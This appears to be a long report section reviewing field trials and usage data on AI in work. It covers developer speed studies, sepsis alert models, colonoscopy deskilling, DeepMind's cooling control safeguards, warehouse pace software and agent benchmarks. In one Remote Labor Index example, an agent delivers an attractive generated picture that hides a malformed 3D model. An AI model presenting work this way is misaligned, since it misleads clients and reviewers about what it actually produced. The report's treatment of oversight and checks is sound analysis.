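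An employer who asks staff whether AI saves time could get a confident but wrong answer. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, 77% of surveyed staff agreed that AI suggestions made them faster. They may well be right, but METR's developers also believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. By then, many were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can complete a task while the developer does something else. The role had moved some way from providing capabilities towards executing activities. METR (2026) published these estimates for the change in working time, where a negative number means that developers were faster with AI:

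| Developers and period | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original 16, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to the condition without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from joining. People who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting how long each task took.

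The missing tasks were probably those where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speedup is likely larger than its estimates. It believes that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. The 19% slowdown is therefore not good evidence of how current agents affect developers' speed. The follow-up also showed that METR's method no longer worked well, because it relied on developers being willing to do half their tasks without AI. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, a fixed set of tasks, or assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. The last option would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part.

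### One professional with AI, or two without

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether employees at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble need a human partner less when they develop ideas with AI. The working paper covered 776 professionals, and the published version covers 791.

Between May and July 2024, each participant spent a day in an online workshop, developing a proposal for a real problem in their business unit. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Evaluators who didn't know how participants had worked then rated the proposals.

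The researchers present the AI as a teammate, and participants did develop their proposals with it, which is coproduction. But the AI worked through prompts and had no responsibility of its own, so "providing capabilities" describes its role almost as well.

The table compares each arrangement with people who worked alone without AI. The last column translates the result, assuming quality scores follow a bell curve.

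| Arrangement | Quality gain, in standard deviations | Share of unaided individuals' proposals that the average proposal would beat |
|---|---|---|
| Pair without AI | 0.24 | 60% |
| Individual with AI | 0.37 | 64% |
| Pair with AI | 0.39 | 65% |

On average, one person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. Adding a human partner to someone who had AI raised quality by only 0.02 standard deviations. The difference between pairs with and without AI wasn't statistically significant, so the benefit of AI is clearest for people who work alone.

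AI also reduced the differences between specialists' proposals. Research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff market-focused ones when they worked without AI, but both groups produced more balanced proposals when they used it. AI users also reported a more positive change in mood over the task. However, they had received an hour of training in using the tool, as part of a programme to teach employees about generative AI and its uses in their work. The workshop was also too short to show whether their enthusiasm lasted.

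An employer shouldn't conclude that it can halve its product teams, because the evaluators judged early proposals, not products. Proposals written with AI were also much longer, which may have made them look more thorough. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI mostly improved the ideas people generated, while human judgement remained useful for choosing between them. A second person might therefore be more valuable for choosing ideas than for generating them.

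### An agent in the shared workspace

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, gave the AI more freedom to act. They recruited 2,234 members of the American public, rather than employees, through the research platform Prolific to write advertisements for a think tank's annual report. They paid each participant $9 for a session with 40 minutes of work. Some participants worked with another participant and others with an agent built on GPT-4o, but the researchers didn't tell them which until the end.

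The agent could see the shared workspace, send messages, edit text, and choose or generate images. Every ten seconds, the platform prompted it to act or wait. Either partner could do almost any part of the work, which makes this coproduction in the full sense. But only the human partner could submit an advertisement, so each one needed a person's approval.

People with an agent sent 56% more messages than those with a human partner, made 73% fewer direct edits to the text and delegated 17% more work. Their messages contained more instructions, suggestions and planning, whereas people with a human partner used more of theirs to build rapport and express concern. In effect, people with an agent did less writing and more directing. Ju and Aral didn't measure how well these people checked the text their agents wrote.

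Independent raters judged that human–AI teams produced better text than human pairs (by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale) but worse images (by 0.14 points). The human–AI teams' advertisements also resembled each other more, which no participant could have noticed from a single workspace. Ju and Aral then ran 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them nearly five million times. Better text led to more clicks, but advertisements from human–AI teams and human pairs performed about equally well overall.

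Human–AI teams made 50% more advertisements per worker than human pairs. Since a human pair has two workers, each pair made about 7.7 advertisements and each human–AI team about 5.8. The agent therefore replaced some, but not all, of a human partner's output. No one in the experiment worked alone, so it didn't measure how much more a person makes with an agent than alone.

People who sent their agent more task-related messages produced more and better advertisements, while those who delegated more got better but more similar text. These patterns could guide training, but Ju and Aral randomised only the partner, not how people worked with it, so participants who gave clear instructions may simply have been better at the task.

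### Why the trials disagree

Skill explains part of the difference. Novices in customer support gained a great deal from AI, while the best staff gained nothing and METR's veteran developers lost time. The AI gave novices knowledge that experts already had. But AI also helped radiologists, who are specialists, and the participants at Procter & Gamble, who had worked at the company for more than ten years on average.

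The task seems to matter at least as much. A mammogram contains most of the information the software needs to score it, whereas a change to a million-line program may depend on decisions that nobody wrote down. Customer support falls in between. There, AI shortened chats most for moderately rare problems, by about 14%, compared with 10% for the most common and 11% for the rarest. Staff already knew how to deal with common problems, and the software had too few examples of the rarest ones to learn from.

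The age of the model also matters, but a newer model doesn't guarantee a better result. GPT-3 helped support staff in 2020, while the much stronger Claude models of early 2025 slowed developers down. Model generations are easiest to compare when the task and people stay similar. The closest case is METR's ten returning developers, whose results moved in the AI's favour. But that experiment began with the agents of 2025, and the other trials used older software, so none measures what the strongest agents of late 2026 can do.

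Researchers can also reach opposite conclusions from the same work by measuring different outcomes. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, so a study that counted lines would have reported a large gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts from a similar count, Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa's models imply that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output if each line is as useful and concise as before, but the 2025 trial gives reason to doubt that assumption. Kwa presents this as a personal estimate, and others at METR disagree with it.

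Results can also appear to conflict because studies use different comparisons. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that human–AI teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. As Ju and Aral point out, it also found that the teams did better than people working alone, which is usually the only comparison field trials make. None of the trials here had a group in which the AI worked alone, so they can show whether AI helps people but not whether people improve on the AI. An employer needs to know both to decide whether to move an agent from providing information to executing activities.

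### Rare failures, lasting skills and other people's work

Most field trials are too small to detect rare failures. If an agent makes no serious errors in n independent tasks, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. METR's first trial had 136 tasks with AI allowed. Even if none of them had ended in a serious error, the true rate on similar tasks could still be as high as about one in 45. Even MASAI, with almost 106,000 women, was too small to establish whether AI changed the number of interval cancers, a rare harm.

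Averages can also hide serious failures. A support worker who resolves 15% more problems might still pass on one disastrous instruction about payroll taxes, and the count of resolved chats would barely change. To catch these failures, researchers would need to grade errors by severity and keep looking for them after the task ends, as MASAI did by tracking later diagnoses.

Long-term skill is even harder to measure. Ju and Aral's participants worked for 40 minutes and those at Procter & Gamble for a day. The customer-support study has better evidence because the software sometimes broke down. During these outages, staff who had used it still finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they had it, and the benefit grew with months of use. The benefit appeared among staff who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them. This suggests workers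 learned from the AI. However, outages were rare, the estimates are imprecise, and the researchers could measure only how long chats lasted, not whether staff solved the problem.

The result may not apply to other AI roles. A suggested reply shows a novice what a good answer looks like, whereas software that marks suspicious findings does some of the searching for the doctor. Colonoscopy research has raised the possibility that doctors lose skill when they use such software. MASAI didn't report how well its radiologists read mammograms without AI after months of using it.

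Trials can also miss work that passes to colleagues. METR counted the time developers spent on a task before and after another developer reviewed it, but not the reviewer's time, so its trial can't show whether AI gave reviewers more work. In customer support, customers asked to speak to a supervisor less often, which is some evidence that supervisors had less work. At Procter & Gamble, someone still has to read the longer proposals and decide which to develop. Ju and Aral recruited 1,168 people to rate the advertisements in their trial. An employer whose staff produce 50% more drafts would have to find its own reviewers or publish more work that nobody has compared with the alternatives.

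## Alarm, detection and control systems in daily use

Few field trials last more than a few months, but hospitals, factories and warehouses have used software to watch or direct work for years. Their records show how often alarms sound, how many are true and how many workers get hurt. The records are less useful for identifying causes, because employers rarely introduce a system in a way that leaves a fair comparison group.

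### Hospital alarms

Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013 (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms in those 31 days. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

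Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 audible alarms for six heart-rhythm types and found that 88.8% were false. Even true alarms often needed no action. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat. The 88.8% applies only to the six rhythm types, so other alarms, such as those for low oxygen, may be more or less accurate. But such a high rate is not unusual. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites studies in which 86% to 99.5% of monitor alarms were false.

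Some of the false alarms occurred because the software could miss heartbeats that looked small on some of the monitor's electrical channels, even though they were clear on others. Other alarms came from the hospital's choices. The manufacturer had set the monitor to report atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, with a silent message, but the hospital had changed this to a beep. A patient who always has that rhythm can set off the beep repeatedly without any change in condition. Drew and colleagues recommended an alarm only when the rhythm starts or stops.

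Better monitors would solve only part of the problem. Bridi, Louro and Silva (2014), in *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, counted 426 alarms in 40 hours in a Brazilian coronary unit, and 199 of them came from equipment other than monitors, such as infusion pumps and ventilators. Even if each manufacturer makes reasonable decisions about its own device, the devices together can still produce too many alarms for the nurse.

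### Alarm limits in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants base their alarm limits on how many alarms one operator can handle. EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, says that in steady operation an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. An operator should be able to manage up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes after something goes wrong.

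The International Society of Automation's standard ISA-18.2 has similar targets and defines an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response. Engineers therefore have to write down what causes each alarm, what happens if the operator ignores it and what the operator should do. If the operator doesn't need to do anything, the signal may go in a log, but it shouldn't be an alarm.

One alarm per ten minutes is 144 a day, so a single San Francisco bed produced more alarms than the limit for a plant operator. The comparison is rough, since a nurse can often see at once that a patient set off the alarm by brushing her teeth. The plant limits are also benchmarks set by practitioners rather than thresholds found in experiments, and a plant could meet them by deleting useful alarms. An employer can still apply the same method to AI agents by deciding how many alerts a person can handle before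 choosing which agents will send them.

### Two sepsis systems with opposite reputations

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. Many American hospitals use software that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis using their medical record and alerts staff when the risk is high. The software's role is monitoring, because doctors and nurses still decide what to do.

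The best-known critical study examined a sepsis prediction model from Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. According to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of hospitalisations, and only about one alert in eight was correct.

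The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, has a much better reputation. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied it at five hospitals with more than 590,000 patient encounters. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports their main result. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for patient differences (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1).

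Wong's team measured how many sepsis cases the model found, while the TREWS study compared patients whose alerts got a quick response with patients whose alerts didn't. Response speed was not randomly assigned. A quick response may have saved lives, but clinicians may also respond faster when a ward is well staffed or a case is straightforward. A less accurate system could show the same pattern. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the TREWS study a trial that showed reduced mortality, which makes the evidence sound stronger than it is.

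The systems themselves also differed. Epic developed its model using a definition of sepsis that relied on billing codes, which one of the Michigan researchers calls imprecise in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so it could score a patient as high-risk because a doctor already suspected an infection. Such an alert takes up the doctor's attention without adding information. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

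The developers of TREWS worked with nurses and intensive care doctors from the start. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. Involving staff in development may well explain part of the difference between the two models, but nobody has tested the same model with and without that involvement.

### Better predictions, many false alerts

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. They set the alert threshold at each system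 so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Measure | Version 1, Michigan, 2021 study | Version 1, four systems, 2026 study | Version 2, four systems, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.63 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of sepsis cases caught | 33% | 60% (fixed) | 60% (fixed) |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 12% | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The area under the curve is the chance that the model scores a patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Version 2 was better at every site but still flagged three to seven patients without sepsis for each one who had it, largely because sepsis is rare. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that begins within the next 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the number of alerts but not make them more accurate.

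The score threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or get far too many alerts. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria before the model could usefully score them, and the accuracy figures exclude those patients.

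The alerts could also have raised their own measured accuracy. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, among other criteria. If an alert prompted those steps, a doubtful case might count as a correct prediction. The study would also miss any patient whose sepsis nobody treated. Wong and colleagues found that the rate of sepsis didn't change after version 2 arrived, which makes a large distortion less likely. They didn't measure whether the alerts reduced deaths.

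A randomised trial in Thailand gives better evidence that alerts change care. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under usual care. The trial took place at one hospital, and faster antibiotics do not guarantee that more patients survive. Only three of the 11 studies in that review measured anything other than the accuracy of the predictions.

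### Agents that sort security alerts

Companies' security teams receive many reports of suspicious emails and logins, most of them harmless. An AI agent can investigate each report, give a verdict and move the worst to the top of the queue. In 2025, Microsoft researcher James Bono published a randomised trial of Microsoft's agent for sorting emails that employees report as phishing. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of work as analysts without it. Their verdicts were also more accurate, and they spent 53% more time on malicious emails.

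Bono also found that analysts didn't simply accept the agent's verdict when it called an email malicious. Marking an attack as harmless is a more dangerous error, because the email may drop to the bottom of the queue, where nobody looks. The study was a test run by the product's maker, so it doesn't establish how many attacks get through in daily use.

Analysts at one working security centre gave a language model a more modest role. Singh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked it over ten months. The analysts mostly asked it to explain technical data, such as an unfamiliar command, or to improve their writing. They made the decisions about alerts themselves. This kind of help doesn't add alerts or shorten the queue of alerts waiting for review.

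How much work a sorting agent saves depends on which alerts the team lets it close. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 alerts and labels 900 harmless. If analysts handle the other 100 and spot-check 5% of the closed ones, they review 145 cases. If they have to read the agent's report on every alert, they still review 1,000 items and also have to evaluate the agent's argument in each. The first arrangement takes less work, but a spot check of 45 cases will probably miss an error that occurs once in 900.

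### Do doctors lose skill when AI finds the polyps?

Some colonoscopy systems mark suspected polyps on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. The marks provide information to the doctor, who decides what to remove. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer).

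Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 for a trial. The software switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked with and without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided examinations from the three months before the system was introduced with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

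| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the fall was real and the AI caused it, it also affects how other trials should be read. A comparison within the later period alone would show AI raising detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, although both rates were below the doctors' rate before they had the software.

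A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from the effects of other changes at the same time. Poland's national screening programme stopped in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the extra work, rather than the AI, might explain the drop. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which they could have used to test this explanation.

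The later group of patients was also slightly younger, which lowers detection, but included more men, which raises it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. However, the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases, so the groups could have differed in other ways. The largest fall was at the centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, which might have dropped anyway after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed.

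van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued in a letter to the journal that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the examination when a tool reliably does one part. They recommended regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. Budzyń and two co-authors, replying to this and other letters, described their study as a way to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter.

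Later studies have not found the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the period with AI, 26.7% during it and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but the lasting gain almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had performed each examination.

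After the AI was gone, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their earlier odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This range is consistent with a modest loss, but not with one as large as in Poland, where the adjusted figure was 0.69. However, the studies used different measures, and the Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The less experienced doctors had also gained more than a year of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

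*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) describes a Japanese study that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years and found no decline in unaided adenoma detection. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that it covered a single centre and that the software's developers were on the research team.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, points out that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. It suggests that the software may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. The researchers had matched the patients rather than assigning them at random, so the groups may have differed in ways that the matching missed. But a hospital that tracks only the adenoma detection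 rate would not notice such an effect.

### From advice to control in Google's data centres

In 2016, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind reported that a system had cut the energy used to cool the company's data centres by up to 40%. The system recommended settings for pumps, chillers and other equipment. Operators had to carry out the recommendations and told the developers that this took too much effort and supervision. In 2018, Google let the system adjust the equipment itself. The agent's role changed from providing information to controlling the activities of machines.

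Gasparik, Gamble and Gao described the new arrangement for DeepMind in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). The process repeats every five minutes:

1. The AI collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. It predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and looks for the most efficient one that meets the safety constraints.
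3. It discards actions if it has low confidence in their effects.
4. It checks the chosen action against limits that the operators have defined.
5. The local control system at the data centre checks the instruction again, against its own limits, before carrying it out.
6. If the AI breaks a constraint or the connection fails, the local system returns to its ordinary fixed rules.

Operators can also switch the AI off at any time, and the fixed rules then take over smoothly. Google kept the AI within a narrower range than the equipment could safely handle, giving up some savings for reliability. By Google's own figures, savings were about 12% at first and around 30% after some months.

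Google's AI makes a decision every five minutes, so asking a person to approve each one would mean 288 prompts a day, twice the alarm allowance for a plant operator. Google instead has people set limits on those decisions, which they can do without time pressure, and software enforces the limits. The second check runs separately from the AI, so an error in the model doesn't disable it.

This works well for cooling because temperature is easy to measure and the old rules are a safe fallback. Few office tasks have both features. An employer can limit how many messages a recruiting agent sends, but no sensor can detect an unfair rejection. The operators may also need to run the plant by hand, and Google's account does not cover how they keep that skill.

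### Software that sets the pace of work

In many warehouses, software controls people's work by assigning each worker the next item to pick, while her handheld scanner records how long each pick takes and how long she pauses. This reduces her discretion over the order and speed of the work, and can reduce her supervisor's too. Amazon dismissed about 300 workers at one Baltimore warehouse for low productivity in roughly a year, according to company documents published by The Verge in 2019. The system generated warnings and dismissals automatically, although Amazon said supervisors could override it.

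The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions, used injury reports that American employers must file with the government to calculate that Amazon's warehouses had 6.6 serious injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2022, compared with 3.2 at other warehouses. The unions have an interest in the comparison. Amazon's warehouses also differ from others in size, goods and equipment, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of software-set pace.

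A 2024 report by the majority staff of the US Senate's labour committee described two internal Amazon studies, one linking faster work to more injuries and the other linking the number of items picked in a shift to back injuries. According to the report, the company declined to adopt changes that might have reduced productivity. Amazon rejected this account and said that a later internal review had found that the first study's analysis was wrong.

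*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, uses a stronger comparison, examining how injuries changed at Amazon warehouses that introduced robots to bring shelves to workers. Severe injuries fell by about 40%, while less severe ones rose by about 77%. The robots removed some walking and heavy work, but people stood in one place and repeated the same movements faster. An employer that counted only severe injuries would call the system a success. The study measures the combined effect of the robots and the work targets that came with them, so it can't show what would happen if the employer kept the robots and lowered the targets.

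Delivery platforms can shorten delivery times without anyone choosing a new target. In 2020, the Chinese magazine *Renwu* reported that the maximum time for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018. Riders who feared a penalty for lateness sped or ran red lights, and the software used their faster trips to calculate shorter times. After the article appeared, the platform Meituan promised riders eight extra minutes of flexibility. A fixed minimum for the time allowed would work like the limits in Google's data centres, except that the operators there set their own limits, which riders don't.

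## Task tests and usage records of agents that execute work

An executing agent does the work itself, so an employer needs to know how often it finishes a job to an acceptable standard without help. Researchers estimate this by giving agents tasks from real occupations. Usage records instead show how much freedom people give agents and how much of the output anyone checks.

### Freelance projects and professional tasks

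The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests agents on 240 real freelance assignments, such as 3D models, floor plans, animations and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that they total over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $600 each. An agent receives the client's brief and files and produces the deliverable alone. Human judges then compare the result with a paid professional's work. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they consider the agent's work at least as good.

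These results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The last column converts the rates into numbers of projects.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent when the test appeared | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

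The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the first result to October 2025 and the latest to July 2026, and gives the latest as 16.1%.

The rise reflects improvements in both the models and their set-up. Each of the newer models had a virtual computer with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised the drafts, and the first revised them until the second agent approved them or the budget ran out.

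Some failures were hard to spot. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work.

The Center also tried replacing its human judges with an AI agent, which it tuned to match human verdicts on earlier models. This judge was too lenient on newer models, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for the human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. The Center attributes this to the judge's lack of skill with the professional software needed to inspect a 3D model or a video, a weakness it shares with the agents it grades, for the same reasons. An employer who uses one agent to check another could have this problem too.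 Anthropic's automated check did much better at blocking dangerous commands, but a single command is easier to judge than a finished design.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers more recent models. It has 122 public tasks from 55 branches of industry, with outcomes that evaluators can verify. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%. Gemini passed only four more tasks than Astra, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is better. Gemini's average score was 77.4%, far above its pass rate, which suggests that it completed large parts of many tasks it failed. Reviewers can take a long time to find the errors in such work, because most of it is correct.

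These pass rates are higher than those on the Remote Labor Index, but the tasks, models and standards all differ. Neither test shows what share of a job an agent could take over. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests for Epoch AI. They expect agents to become more useful in practice as scores on such tests rise. But they argue that even high scores wouldn't mean agents could do whole jobs, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

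The tests leave out follow-up, among other things. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, distinguish work that ends when the agent delivers a result from work that stays open while other people respond or circumstances change. An agent that writes a job advertisement is finished once the text is good, but one that fills the position has to remember for weeks which applicants are waiting and notice when a manager changes the requirements.

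### Half the time and four times in five

METR summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, at nearly five hours. Newer models have longer horizons, calculated the same way.

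An agent with a five-hour horizon fails half of all five-hour tasks, so few employers would let it do them unsupervised. METR therefore also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. To estimate both, it fits a curve to the agent's results on tasks of different lengths:

success rate = 1 ÷ [1 + (task length ÷ h)^b]

Here h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a success rate of 80%, successes must outnumber failures by four to one, so (task length ÷ h)^b must equal one-quarter. The task can then be only a quarter as long as h if b is 1, and only a tenth as long if b is 0.6.

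The table applies the formula to a five-hour horizon. The two values of b are illustrative.

| Success rate required | Longest task if b = 1 | Longest task if b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| 80% | 75 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 90% | 33 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 99% | 3 minutes | Under 10 seconds |

The gap is wide because length is only one of the things that make a task hard. An agent will fail some short tasks and complete some very long ones, so its success rate changes slowly with length, and an employer has to shorten the tasks a great deal to raise it from 50% to 80%. The 99% row shouldn't be taken literally, since it assumes that the curve holds for tasks of a few seconds, but it illustrates why a long horizon is little evidence that an agent can do work that has to be right nearly every time.

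Even an 80% success rate leaves 20 failures in every 100 tasks. That may be acceptable if failures are obvious and easy to correct, as when a program doesn't run and the agent can try again. The same rate is much worse if the agent makes payments and a wrong one looks correct. An employer should first decide what failure rate the work can tolerate, then choose tasks short enough for the agent to meet it or pay for checks.

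Time horizons also depend on the kind of work. When the Center for AI Safety grouped its freelance projects by how long they had taken professionals, agents did no worse on the longer ones. Agents couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some digital art and coding that takes a person hours. A manager can't infer from a horizon measured largely on software tasks that an agent will complete a one-hour design job.

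### How far companies let agents run

In 2025, most companies that used agents limited them to short, fixed workflows. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed 306 people who build agents and focused on 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 respondents for these systems who reported how many steps the agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five.

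Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 development teams, 16 of which had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians obtain insurance approvals, always looks up the patient's coverage, then assesses whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent works alone within each task but doesn't choose the tasks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in an isolated environment with strict automated checks.

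The teams also limited what a mistake could damage. One company's agent investigates software incidents and writes reports for engineers, but can't change the live system. Two teams had an AI model score its confidence in each answer. They sent experts the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones, so that the experts could also catch errors the model was confident about.

A low step count shows that a person gets involved early, but not how carefully they check the agent's work. The sample leans towards the researchers' professional contacts and people who attended events about agents, and data collection ended in November 2025. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

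Anthropic's February 2026 study covers far more activity in less depth. It sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) made by agents that customers had built on Claude. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

People were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where mistakes are presumably harder to find. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. It treats these figures as upper bounds because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a person when none was involved.

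### Who decides what in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. To protect privacy, AI models, rather than people, read the transcripts. One model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions concern what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished, while execution decisions concern which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

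On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions. Each user prompt led to around ten actions. The number was about eight when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

In Alter's terms, the agent mostly executes activities, while people still do much of the planning. However, the percentages weight every decision equally. Choosing a command counts as one execution decision whether the command lists files or deletes a database. A user who makes nearly all the planning decisions may therefore have no say in an action that does serious damage.

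A model also rated each user's expertise in the task, based on how precise the instructions were, what the user asked Claude to verify, and who corrected whom. An accountant who has never programmed counts as an expert if she can state exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce. The table compares outcomes after adjusting for the type and value of the work, the month, the subject, and whether the user worked in software.

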